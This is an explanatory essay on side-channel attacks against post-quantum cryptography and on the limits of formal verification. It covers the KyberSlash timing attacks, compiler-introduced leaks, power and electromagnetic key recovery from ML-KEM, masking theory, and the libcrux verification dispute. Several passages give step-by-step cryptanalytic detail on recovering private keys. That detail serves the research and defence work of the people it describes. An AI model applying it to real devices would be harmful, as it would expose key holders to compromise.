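In ML-KEM, the only practical way to make a valid ciphertext is to start from the message, so an attacker learns nothing new by having it decrypted. The proof that ML-KEM resists chosen-ciphertext attacks relies mainly on this idea. But the receiver can't reject a crafted ciphertext until it has decrypted and re-encrypted it, and both steps handle values that depend on the private key. RSA servers had the same problem with padding. Comparing the re-encrypted ciphertext with the received one can also leak information if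 the comparison stops at the first byte that differs. In 2020 Qian Guo, Thomas Johansson and Alexander Nilsson used such a leak to attack FrodoKEM, another candidate in the competition.

### KyberSlash

Kyber's official code rounded a number t by doubling it, adding 1,664, dividing by 3,329 and keeping the last bit of the result. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division could reveal the private key, because processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is faster and, on most processors, takes the same time for all numbers. A programmer who checked the compiled program would therefore probably have found no division in it. But the compiler GCC generally keeps the division when programmers ask for the smallest possible program, as they often do for small devices.

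On a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap single-board computer, the division takes 20 processor cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3,329, another two from 4,096 and one more from 8,192. The attack uses these jumps:

1. The attacker crafts a ciphertext for which one of the 256 decrypted numbers is 208 − 72s, where s is one number in the private key.
2. If s is 3, this gives −8, which is 3,321 modulo 3,329. The processor has to divide 2 × 3,321 + 1,664 = 8,306, which is slow.
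3. For any other s, the decrypted number is between 64 and 424. The processor divides at most 2,512, which takes 23 cycles less, or about 26 billionths of a second.
4. The crafted ciphertext keeps the other 255 decrypted numbers between 1,865 and 2,297, where every division takes the same time.

The decrypted bit is 0 in both cases, so the timing reveals information that even the decrypted message doesn't. Replacing 72 with −72 singles out s = −3, and replacing it with 107 separates 2 and 3 from the smaller values. The researchers used seven such ciphertexts for each number in the key and repeated the measurements to average out noise.

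This attack is now called KyberSlash1. Prasanna Ravi and Matthias Kannwischer then found more divisions by 3,329 in the code that compresses ciphertexts. *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* (Ravi, 2023) suggests that others had overlooked them because ciphertexts are normally public. But the ciphertext from re-encryption is secret, because it depends on how the private key decrypted the attacker's input.

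These later divisions make the stronger attack, KyberSlash2, possible. The attacker picks two messages that differ in one bit and crafts a ciphertext that decrypts to one or the other, depending on a number in the secret key. Since the hash determines the random choices, the two messages have completely different re-encryptions. Re-encryption gives ML-KEM its chosen-ciphertext security, but here it also amplifies the leak. In Kyber768, the middle version, each re-encryption involves 1,024 divisions, so the total times can differ by far more than one division would allow. The attacker can compute both re-encryptions in advance from the public key, and Bernstein and colleagues chose the pairs of messages with the largest time difference from 100,000 candidates.

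| Attack | Target | Where the attacker measured time | Decapsulations timed | Duration | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 | Kyber512, Raspberry Pi 2 | Another program on the same processor | Up to 1.8 million | 2 to 3.5 hours | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Kyber768, Cortex-M4 microcontroller | On the chip itself | 6,144 | 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Kyber768, Cortex-M4 slowed to 24 MHz | A second board | 24,576 | 20 minutes | 10 of 10 |
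| KyberSlash2 | Kyber768, Cortex-A55 phone processor | On the device | 36.9 million | Not reported | 1 of 1 |

Decapsulation is the receiver's whole procedure of decrypting, re-encrypting and comparing. Bernstein and colleagues describe the attack from a second board as remote because the attacker runs no code on the target. But wires connected the two boards, and the researchers had slowed the target to a seventh of its normal speed. They didn't try the attack over a network.

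The attacker also needs a key that stays in use for thousands of decapsulations. When a browser connects to a website, it normally generates a fresh ML-KEM key and uses it once. Keys that protect stored data or identify a server last longer, so they are at greater risk.

### Finding the divisions

Goutam Tamvada, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Franziskus Kiefer found the first division in late 2023 while preparing a machine-checked proof of their own Kyber code. They had labelled each value as secret or public, and their tool rejected any division of a secret. But they had labelled ciphertexts as public, so the tool missed the KyberSlash2 divisions.

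To look for similar problems elsewhere, Bernstein and colleagues modified Valgrind, a tool that tracks data as a program runs, to warn when a division uses secret data. They ran it on 1,283 implementations of many kinds of cryptography, all written to avoid secret-dependent branches and memory addresses, and on four implementations of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. The scan took 87 minutes on a 128-core machine and flagged only New Hope. When they added every key-agreement scheme in the collection, including code not written to hide timing, the tool flagged 556 lines in 139 implementations. They did not determine how many of these an attacker could exploit. The scan also covered only one type of processor and only the code that ran.

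### A branch that wasn't in the source code

The official code had a second timing leak, listed as CVE-2024-37880. During re-encryption, the receiver has to convert each message bit into 0 or 1,665. Kyber's programmers avoided an "if" statement because it would have made the timing depend on the bit. Instead, they turned each bit into a mask of all 0s or all 1s and combined the mask with 1,665, which takes the same steps either way. With some common settings, versions 15 to 18 of the compiler Clang compiled this into a branch that depended on the secret bit.

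*Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) announced the flaw that June and reported recovering an ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes on a laptop. Purnal's employer, the security company PQShield, explains that the attack worked by timing complete decapsulations, even though each takes more than 100,000 cycles and contains only one affected routine. Kyber's developers fixed the leak by moving the masking operation into a separate file, where Clang could no longer detect that the mask had only two possible values. OSV's *CVE-2024-37880* (2024) scores the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and lists it as exploitable over a network, but the published demonstration ran on a single machine.

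### Attacks with the device in hand

Constant-time code stops nearly all timing attacks but doesn't hide a chip's power use or radiation. To stop timing attacks, the KyberSlash patch replaced the division with a multiplication by 80,635 (about 2²⁸/3,329) and then dropped the last 28 bits of the result. In *Simple Power Analysis assisted Chosen Cipher-Text Attack on ML-KEM*, Berzati, Calle Viera and colleagues recovered the private key from the patched code's power use.

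The patched code doubles a number and adds 1,665 before multiplying. If the number is −416, the result is 833, which has four 1s in binary. If it is −1,248, the result is −831, which has 25 1s when stored in 32 bits. Processing these two results uses noticeably different amounts of power, which reveals whether the message bit is 0 or 1. With crafted ciphertexts, one recording gives the attacker a yes-or-no answer about each of 256 numbers in the key. Three answers per number are enough to distinguish seven possible values, so an ML-KEM-512 key takes six recordings, or about 30 seconds. The attacker first needs 84 reference recordings, which took about eight minutes but don't require knowing the key. Shuffling, a common defence that processes the numbers in random order, lengthened the attack to about two and a half hours.

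The patch worked as intended, since the official code was never designed to resist power analysis. Berzati and colleagues suggest a change that reduces the leak and adds no overhead, but say that real protection requires masking, which splits each secret into random shares so that no single share reveals anything about it.

Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, measured electromagnetic radiation to test both unprotected and masked code. Ledger's *The Hidden Risk of Side-Channel Attacks on Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes an attack on pqm4, a fast implementation for microcontrollers. The attack targets the multiplication of the private key by the ciphertext and predicts how many 1s each guess would produce, as in the power attacks on AES. About 40 recordings, made in under a minute, were enough to identify the correct value. The published results cover one pair of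 the key's numbers, but the same method should work for the rest.

Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* describes an attack on Kyber's official code that used about 400 recordings. The researchers trained a small neural network once for each of the 3,329 possible values and chose the value for which it learned best. They say the method needs no assumption about how the chip leaks, but they trained the network to predict the number of 1s, which relies on the same assumption as the 40-recording attack.

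In Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768*, masking defeated the simple attack because no single moment in the recording revealed the secret. But each of the two shares still leaked separately, so the researchers measured how far the signal deviated from its average at two moments, one for each share, and multiplied the deviations. The product depended on the secret, and about 200 recordings were enough to find the correct value. That number excludes the 100,000 executions the team recorded to find the right two moments.

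The comparison at the end of decapsulation also leaks information through its power use. In *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification*, Ranney, Makaram and colleagues (2026) slightly altered valid ciphertexts. If the receiver still recovers the right message, the two ciphertexts it compares are almost identical. Otherwise about half their bits differ, and the comparison uses more power. Each outcome gives the attacker an inequality about the private key, and 6,000 to 8,000 inequalities are enough to solve for the key.

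Hardware that compared more bits at once was faster but easier to attack this way. On an FPGA that compared 32 bits at a time, the researchers told the two cases apart with 62.9% accuracy, which is too low to recover a key. Accuracy rose to 99.1% with 128 bits and 100% with 512. Masking with four shares left it at 97.9%. With six shares, which should have been safer, accuracy was 98.5% because the chip processed the shares in parallel and their leaks added up. The researchers ran only the comparison step, so a complete device would probably give noisier measurements.

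ML-DSA is exposed in the same way. Researchers used 10,000 recordings of power consumption to extract ML-DSA signing keys from Caliptra, a security component designed to be built into other chips.

All these attacks require physical access to the device, and most of the researchers used development boards that make measurement easy. Smart cards, security keys and hardware wallets are realistic targets because people lose them. Servers are much less realistic targets. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) points out that someone who can attach an oscilloscope to a server could connect it to the memory bus instead.

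### Did AI break Kyber in 2023?

Cloudflare was responding to news reports such as SecurityWeek's *AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm*, which said that Kyber "has been broken" with AI. The reports were about a power attack by Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner of KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked their own masked implementation of Kyber and did not claim to have broken the algorithm.

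Their neural networks learned to read message bits from noisy power recordings. Training took 150,000 recordings, some of them from versions of the code with fewer shares, which a real attacker is unlikely to have. The attack recovered the shared key 0.12% of the time from one recording of a two-share version, and 87% of the time from 20 recordings of a six-share version. That is a strong result against masking, but the attack did not test the equations that Kyber's security rests on. Researchers had already been using machine learning in side-channel attacks since about 2010. In IQT News' *Moody*, Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum project, said the work would not affect standardization.

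### Did open review catch the leaks early enough?

Kyber's developers fixed both timing leaks in the official code before NIST published the final standard. Outsiders could find the leaks because the code was public, and the fixes didn't change the algorithm. RSA padding in TLS has a much worse record, since programmers were still patching it two decades after the first attack.

But the leaks could have come to light much sooner. Kocher's 1996 paper on timing attacks had already listed division instructions and compiler optimisations as sources of timing variation. By the time researchers reported the division, seven years into NIST's process, it had spread to many other libraries, and at least 12 needed patches, including Cloudflare's and Amazon's. Cloudflare had been using Kyber across its network since before March 2023. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, who works on cryptographic hardware, admitted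 he shared some of the blame for not reporting timing problems in the official code more widely.

Communication was slow as well. Kyber's maintainers patched the first division on 1 December 2023 without announcing it. Two weeks later, while the finders were still contacting other projects one by one, *variable-time Kyber ref software* (Bernstein, 2023) independently reported the problem in public. Peter Schwabe, one of Kyber's designers, conceded that he could have posted a notice, and asked whether Bernstein had found a processor on which the timing really varied. Bernstein named one the same day. He soon advised developers, on his KyberSlash website, to patch without waiting for a working attack, and he published a working attack on 30 December.

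NIST's draft standard specified what an implementation must compute, but gave little guidance on how to compute it safely. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic programmer, wanted the standard to include more. Bernstein preferred a separate document that NIST could correct more easily. Rod Chapman's experience suggests that programmers needed such guidance. He wrote an implementation without looking at anyone else's code. In the discussion of Ravi's announcement, he reported that his code contained 12 division instructions when compiled for small size.

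In 2026 the same mistake turned up in RustCrypto's implementation of ML-DSA. During signing, the code divided values derived from the private key by a public constant to split them into high and low parts. Project Eleven, a post-quantum security company, says the timing could in principle reveal information about the signing key, but does not report that anyone has recovered one. RustCrypto's developers replaced the division with multiplications and shifts, as Kyber's developers had done more than two years earlier.

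## Can leakage be brought inside the proof?

The timing and power attacks on RSA, AES and ML-KEM all used information that the security game leaves out. Since 2003 cryptographers have tried to add this leakage to the game, so that a proof also covers attackers who measure the device. An attacker who sees everything inside a device sees the key, so every such proof must assume a limit on leakage. The proof applies to a real chip only if the chip's leakage stays within that limit.

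### Limits that engineers can't check

*Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2003) models an attacker who chooses what to measure while the device runs. Its best-known axiom is that only computation leaks information, so data stays secret while untouched in memory. The paper shows that some basic theorems of ordinary cryptography fail in this setting, and it constructs a random-number generator that is provably secure in it.

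An evaluator can test the axiom by trying to read idle memory, and ordinary computers fail the test. In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues found that memory chips keep their contents for seconds after the power goes off, or for minutes if chilled, and used this to recover disk-encryption keys. LoongLeak also violates the axiom, because it exposes data that other programs have left idle in the cache.

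Bounded-leakage models drop the axiom that only computation leaks information. Alwen, Dodis and Wichs explain in *Survey* that the attacker may learn anything about the key, as long as the total stays below a fixed number of bits. A device that runs long enough will leak more than any fixed limit, so later models limit the leakage per period and have the device refresh its key between periods. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* describes encryption and signatures that stay secure even if a constant fraction of the secret memory leaks in every period.

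Hardware engineers have no good way to check such a bound. Standaert, Pereira and Yu, in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions*, mention an attack whose power measurements filled more than 1.5 gigabits, while the shortest AES key has 128 bits. Most of such a recording is noise or repetition, but even a little noise-free data would leak too much. If each of AES's ten rounds revealed only how many of the 128 bits in its result are 1s, each count would give up to about seven bits of information. By their rough formula, a single encryption would then reduce the uncertainty about the key from 128 bits to about 58.

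Standaert and his co-authors proposed an assumption that a laboratory could test. An evaluator receives either real recordings or fake ones made on the same hardware without the secret key. If nobody can tell them apart, the real ones reveal nothing about the key. To make a fake, they took two recordings made with the same random key, one that began with the right plaintext and one that ended with the right ciphertext, and joined the first half of the former to the second half of the latter.

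A year later Longo Galea, Martin and colleagues, in *Simulatable Leakage*, identified the fakes on several devices. Points in a real recording correlate, and in the fakes the correlation dropped at the join. Deprez, Momin and Standaert, in *Simulatable Leakage, Revisited*, got the same result in 2026 on two other chips. They expect smaller transistors to make the problem worse, because neighbouring parts of the chip then affect each other more. They write that nobody has proposed a significantly better assumption in more than a decade.

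### Splitting a bit into shares

Masking has had more practical success. *Private Circuits*, by Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, considers an attacker who can read any t wires of a circuit in each clock cycle, for example by touching them with fine needles. In this probing model, the designer has to predict how much information escapes, but not how it escapes. Reading more wires also costs the attacker more money, since a probing station with five needles is considerably more expensive than a station with one.

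To hide a bit a in three shares, the device picks a₁ and a₂ at random and sets a₃ = a ⊕ a₁ ⊕ a₂. A 1 might become 0, 1, 0. Any two shares are just random bits, and only all three together give a. To compute a ⊕ b, the device combines the shares pairwise. An AND gate is harder, because ab is the sum of nine products aᵢbⱼ, and adding them carelessly would bring the shares back together. Ishai and colleagues do it like this:

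1. The device picks three fresh random bits, z₁₂, z₁₃ and z₂₃.
2. It computes z₂₁ = (z₁₂ ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁, and z₃₁ and z₃₂ in the same way.
3. The shares of the result are c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z₁₂ ⊕ z₁₃, c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ z₂₁ ⊕ z₂₃ and c₃ = a₃b₃ ⊕ z₃₁ ⊕ z₃₂.

Combining the three results cancels the random bits and leaves the nine products. For example, suppose a is 1, with shares 0, 1, 0, and b is 1, with shares 1, 1, 1. If the random bits are 1, 0, 1, the results are 1, 0 and 0, which combine to 1.

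The brackets in step 2 matter because if the device computed a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ first, an attacker who read that wire and a₃ could combine them and guess the bit a correctly five times in eight. With the brackets in place, Ishai and colleagues prove that the attacker could have produced everything they see by tossing coins. Their basic proof needs 2t + 1 shares to protect against t needles, so one needle requires three shares, and a small change to the circuit reduces this to t + 1. With three shares, one AND gate becomes nine AND gates and twelve XOR gates, and the gate count grows with the square of the number of shares.

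### Why more shares need so many more measurements

A power measurement covers all the wires at once, but imprecisely. Suppose it lets an attacker guess any one share correctly 60% of the time, which is δ = 0.1 better than chance. The attacker combines the guesses for all d shares, and the result is right if an even number of them are wrong. That happens with probability 1/2 + 2ᵈ⁻¹δᵈ. Boudgoust and Masure (2025), in *Cryptography*, give the same expression, 2ᵈ⁻¹δᵈ, as a general upper limit on what the measurements reveal. An attacker who is right with probability 1/2 + ε needs roughly 1/ε² measurements to be confident:

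| Shares | Chance of guessing the secret bit | Measurements needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100 |
| 2 | 52% | 2,500 |
| 3 | 50.4% | 62,500 |
| 4 | 50.08% | 1.6 million |

Each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by 25, while the designer's work grows only with the square of the number of shares. But the factor of 25 depends on how noisy the attacker's measurements are. An attacker who can read each share with 99% accuracy can still guess a bit split into four shares 96% of the time. That may partly explain how the KTH team could attack six-share Kyber with 20 recordings.

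The calculation also assumes that the noise in one share's measurement is independent of the noise in the others. Deprez and colleagues say that accounting for dependent noise in masking proofs remains a challenge.

### Glitches

The probing model assumes that each wire carries one value per clock cycle. In a real chip, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may flip several times before it settles. These extra flips, called glitches, also use power.

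In the masked AND gate, suppose the random bits arrive last and their wires still carry 0. For a moment the wire for c₃ carries

a₃b₃ ⊕ a₁b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

which involves every share of both secrets. If ab is 1, this value is 1 three times in four. If ab is 0, it is 1 only once in four. An attacker who averages many recordings can see the difference, although the settled values on the wires satisfy the theorem.

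In 2005 Stefan Mangard, Norbert Pramstaller and Elisabeth Oswald had a chip made with two masked AES circuits, and showed that glitches exposed both to power analysis. This was a model gap, and cryptographers extended the model to close it. The following year, Svetla Nikova and two colleagues proposed computing each output share without at least one share of each input, so that no glitch could combine all of an input's shares. In 2018 Sebastian Faust and colleagues strengthened the model's probes, so that a probe on a wire also reveals every signal that has fed into it since the last register, a storage cell that holds a value steady until the next clock tick. Their model also covers transitions, in which a register replaces one share with another and uses an amount of power that depends on both.

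Designers still made mistakes when they joined small masked circuits into large ones. *Hardware Private Circuits* (2021) calls the earlier schemes "flawed" and describes the first building blocks that designers can connect freely, at any level of protection, and that stay secure despite glitches.

### Random probing

The probing model also doesn't cover horizontal attacks, as Belaïd, Normand and Rivain (2025) note in *Masked Circuit Compiler in the Cardinal Random Probing Composability Framework*. A masked multiplication uses each share several times, so an attacker can average out noise within a single recording. Adding shares increases the number of times each one is used, which partly offsets the protection gained.

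Researchers have therefore turned to the random probing model, in which each wire leaks its value with a small probability p. In 2014 Alexandre Duc, Stefan Dziembowski and Faust proved that security in this model implies security against noisy measurements. They also proved that security in the older probing model implies random probing security, but only for a p that shrinks as the circuit grows, so proving random probing security directly gives better guarantees.

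*Design and Analysis of Secure Cryptographic Implementations in the Random Probing Model* (Belaïd, 2026) analyzes an AND gate with two shares and 21 wires. A program checks all 2²¹ sets of wires that might leak in at most three milliseconds. No single leaked wire endangers a secret, but 49 of the 210 possible pairs do. If each wire leaks independently with probability p, the chance of a dangerous leak is about 49p² each time the gate runs, or about one in 20,000 when p is one in a thousand.

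Checking every set is impossible for a whole cipher, so researchers analyse small pieces and prove how the risks combine. Belaïd and Cassiers (2025) report that their tool, PERSEUS, can evaluate AES with eight shares at security levels above 32 bits. At 32 bits, the chance of a dangerous leak is about one in four billion. This is progress in checking masked circuits, but it is far short of the 128 bits that cryptographers usually aim for.

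Someone still has to show that a particular chip is as noisy as the proof requires. In *SoK* (2025), Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues set out a method for doing this, and warn that masking proofs often rest on assumptions that are "sometimes implicit". Masking can also be very slow. Boudgoust and Masure cite a 50-fold slowdown for the signature scheme Dilithium, and argue for designing new schemes with masking in mind.

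### Constant-time code as a contract

On servers and laptops, where attackers are more likely to measure time than power, programmers rely mainly on constant-time code. They keep secrets out of branches, memory addresses and instructions whose duration varies, such as division. The machine should then take the same time whatever the secrets are. For many years programmers assumed this would hold, but processor makers hadn't agreed to it.

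A compiler must preserve a program's results, but it may change how long the program takes to run, as Clang did when it put a secret-dependent branch into Kyber. In 2024 Moritz Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested 44,604 combinations of cryptographic code, compiler settings and processor types. They found that compilers had introduced secret-dependent operations into several highly regarded libraries.

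Spectre, published in January 2018, exploits the same early, guess-based execution as L1TF Reloaded. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading that position, then uses the value as a memory address. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one that points to a secret outside the list. The processor reads the secret and uses it as an address before it detects the mistake, and the attacker can tell from the cache which address it used. The program followed the contract on every path whose results the processor kept.

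Hertzbleed, published in 2022, turns a power attack into a timing attack. When a modern processor reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock frequency. Power use depends on the data, so the frequency does too, and the same number of cycles takes longer for some secrets than for others. Yingchen Wang and colleagues attacked constant-time code for SIKE, then a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. When they guessed a key bit correctly, the ciphertexts they sent filled the rest of the computation with zeros, reducing power use. They extracted complete keys over a network from two libraries, one in 36 hours and the other in 89.

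GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, exploits a feature of Apple's M-series processors. To save time, the processor looks for values in memory that resemble addresses and loads whatever they point to. Boru Chen and colleagues chose inputs that made an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the key was right, then checked the cache to see whether the processor had loaded data from that address. The attack works even on constant-time code, which never uses a secret as an address, because the processor does so itself. It took less than an hour to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key.

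### An endless regress?

This history can look like an endless regress. Proofs that covered only the settled values in a circuit didn't account for leaks from glitches, and code that was safe on its official path leaked through speculative execution. Researchers have since defined constant-time rules that cover speculation, but not clock frequency. Processor designers keep looking for ways to speed up programs by reacting to data, and any of these optimizations could create a new leak.

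There is also evidence that attacks now take more effort. In 2003 Brumley and Boneh needed only two hours and a network connection to the server. GoFetch requires running a program on the victim's machine. Hertzbleed works over a network, but it took days and relied on a peculiarity of SIKE. LoongLeak is an exception that takes little effort, but it affects only two processors.

The argument that attacks become harder is strongest for masking. Once a chip is noisy enough, each additional share multiplies the attacker's work, much as a longer key does. The failures caused by glitches led to better designs that kept this advantage. But noise is harder to guarantee than key length, and a manufacturer can't add shares to a masked circuit already built into a smart card.

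Constant-time code has no such multiplier. Finding a new processor leak takes expert work, but others can then reuse the method on every machine with that leak. Lasting progress therefore depends on compiler and processor designers accepting the contract. Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved in 2020 that a modified version of the C compiler CompCert keeps constant-time code constant-time. Arm and Intel now offer processor modes in which listed instructions take the same time whatever data they process. Turning on Arm's mode disables the feature behind GoFetch on Apple's M3, but not on the M1 or M2. These guarantees cover only the number of clock cycles, so they don't stop Hertzbleed, which exploits changes in the length of each cycle.

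## What escapes when the code itself is formally verified?

A program that takes the same time for every secret can still compute the wrong answer. In formal verification, programmers write down what the code should compute, and a proof tool checks that it does so for every permitted input. This could prevent implementation bugs like Heartbleed or OpenSSL's mistake with the last bytes of OCB messages. People have still found bugs in the verified projects with a public record, nearly all in places where no checked proof applied.

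### What the tool checks and what it takes on trust

To avoid divisions like the ones KyberSlash exploited, ML-KEM code can reduce numbers modulo 3,329 by Barrett reduction, which turns 10,000, for example, into 13. To verify such a function, the programmer specifies a range for the input and requires the output to lie between −3,329 and 3,329 and leave the same remainder as the input. The verification tool either proves that every input in the range produces such an output or reports a failure. Testing, by contrast, could cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs to a whole cipher.

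Proofs like this usually establish that the program never reads or writes outside its own data (memory safety) and that it matches a mathematical specification. Some tools also check that the source code is constant-time, but Bhargavan (2025) points out in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that this check doesn't stop leaks that the compiler or processor introduces.

The guarantees of formal verification depend on the specification matching the published standard, and on the proof tool, compiler and hardware working correctly. A usable library also needs code that connects the verified functions to other programs, and that code is often unverified. The verification boundary separates the code covered by machine-checked proofs from the code that people trust without them.

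### Nine years of HACL*

HACL* is a cryptographic library by researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, and both Firefox and Linux use code from it. The researchers wrote it in F*, a programming language designed for proofs, and a compiler turns most of it into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The compiler adds 1,800 lines of unverified C "stubs", which handle details such as the order in which a processor stores bytes.

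Between 2017 and 2026, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Most of the bugs that Bhargavan describes were in the stubs, which make up about 1.3% of the C and assembly. Users found these bugs, typically on machines that the developers hadn't tested.

At the rate Blessing and colleagues estimated for OpenSSL, HACL* would have had about 135 known vulnerabilities. The comparison favors HACL*, which has none of OpenSSL's error-prone code for certificates and network protocols, and HACL*'s bug history comes from one of its own developers. Still, these two factors don't easily explain such a large difference.

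### The libcrux dispute

Bhargavan also co-founded Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a newer library in Rust. It combines code from HACL*, newly verified code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and hand-written code without proofs. By late 2025 its ML-KEM code was running in Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal.

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different ML-DSA keys from the same seed on two ARM computers. Some ARM processors have an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3 by combining an XOR with a rotation. For processors without it, Bhargavan had written a substitute that passed the wrong arguments, so the hashes were wrong. The substitute had no proof, and the modern machines he tested on never ran it.

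Nadim Kobeissi, who had worked with Bhargavan on the TLS 1.3 proofs, then looked for more vulnerabilities. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen, eleven of them new, in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells security audits, so he and Bhargavan both had a commercial interest in the argument that followed.

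One of the nine was a counter in hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key and computes each nonce from a message number. The standard allows numbers up to 2⁹⁶ − 1, and hpke-rs checked for that limit. But Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that hpke-rs stored the number in 32 bits, so it could never reach the limit. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returned to zero and the nonces repeated, which in AES-GCM exposes messages and allows forgeries. Test builds would have crashed at that point, but release builds continued without an error. At a thousand messages a second under one key, triggering the bug would take about 50 days.

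The errors inside the boundary were of a different kind. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits, and the receiver expands a compressed value x by computing 3,329x/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round with integer division, a program first adds half the divisor:

(3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹)/2ᵈ, dropping the remainder.

The decompression specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That constant is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author had apparently used it for both. When d is 1, decompression should turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665, but the specification gave 832 and 2,496. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) says the specification was wrong for every input. That is slightly overstated, because the two formulas agree about 69% of the time when d is 11.

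The Rust code used the correct formula, so the error in the specification harmed no user. The proof should have failed because the code and the specification disagreed, but the developers had told the build system to accept the relevant module without checking its proof. Their status page still listed the module as fully verified.

Another of the four was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit. A developer had added it in a change meant to remove an unchecked step. The build skipped this proof too, because its module was on a list of slow modules. Bhargavan writes that every change to the library must pass verification again, but Kobeissi found no automated run that included the slow modules.

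### How Cryspen replied

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026, a week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper, that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". That was consistent with the findings published by then, which all concerned unverified code. Kobeissi published the specification errors the same day and kept revising the paper until June. It is therefore unfair to Bhargavan to quote his reply against the final list of thirteen findings, as some of Kobeissi's supporters do.

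Bhargavan also stressed that libcrux was a pre-release library, that its guarantees covered only the verified modules, and that Cryspen had begun describing them more precisely. These points are reasonable, though "pre-release" is a weak defence for code that Firefox and Signal already used. He mentioned two of the reported bugs but not the repeating nonces.

Cryspen closed Kobeissi's proposed fixes and blocked his account, and he says it then applied the fixes without credit. It later became more forthcoming. An advisory on GCVE credits him with first reporting two of the bugs, and Symbolic Software (2026) notes that Cryspen credited him when it fixed two errors in ML-DSA signature checking in March. The blog flyingpenguin, which is firmly on Kobeissi's side, reports in *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* that Bhargavan told The Register "we did not do great with these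 advisories", and that Cryspen then filed advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

Another bug turned up in libcrux's ML-DSA code for Intel's AVX2 instructions. Kobeissi had already shown that the proofs for this code relied on a wrong specification of multiplication. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) describes how the code could accept an invalid signature if the attacker had generated the public key. The bug didn't let attackers forge signatures under someone else's key.

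Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how carefully they documented the boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. These are management issues that a company can fix without any advance in proof technology.

### When the proof is about a translation

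F* can't check Rust directly, so Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust into F* in 35 steps, and F* checks the translation. Nobody has proved that the steps preserve the program's meaning. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses five small programs to demonstrate what could go wrong, but doesn't claim that libcrux contains the same flaws.

One example uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The F* library behind hax declares that a rotation exists but doesn't define its result, so F* can't distinguish a rotation by 16 from one by 15 and would accept a version of ChaCha20 with every rotation off by one. Standard test vectors, which are inputs with known outputs, would catch that mistake immediately.

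A second program sets a bit that it should clear, then includes an assumption that the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts the code, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof tool F* accepts every later claim in the function. Signing and verifying a message still works. A reviewer could find this error by searching the code for assumptions, since hax requires programmers to write them out.

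The argument about loops is weaker. To prove that a loop ends, a programmer names a quantity that shrinks on every pass. If they name none, hax uses the constant 0, so F* has to prove that 0 is less than 0. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) argues that this makes the loop useless for proofs, including the one in ML-DSA that discards signatures revealing too much about the key. But an impossible requirement should make verification fail visibly. A tutorial published alongside Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) shows that it does in hax's Lean version. F* also rejected both of Kobeissi's programs with such loops, though he attributes this to an unrelated limitation. The danger is that developers then exempt the module from checking, which he says they do in practice.

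Kobeissi said the loop default could be fixed with one line, but thought closing other gaps required a different kind of translation, such as the one in a tool called Aeneas. Hax 0.4 now uses Aeneas for Lean but keeps the old translator for F*.

### A verified program under attack

An independent test in April 2026 also involved the proof assistant Lean. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

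kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker wouldn't know about the proofs, and gave the code to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in altered input until something crashes, for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the verified code, and two bugs elsewhere:

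- The part of lean-zip that reads archive headers had no proofs. It believed whatever file size the header declared, so a 156-byte file could make it run out of memory and crash.
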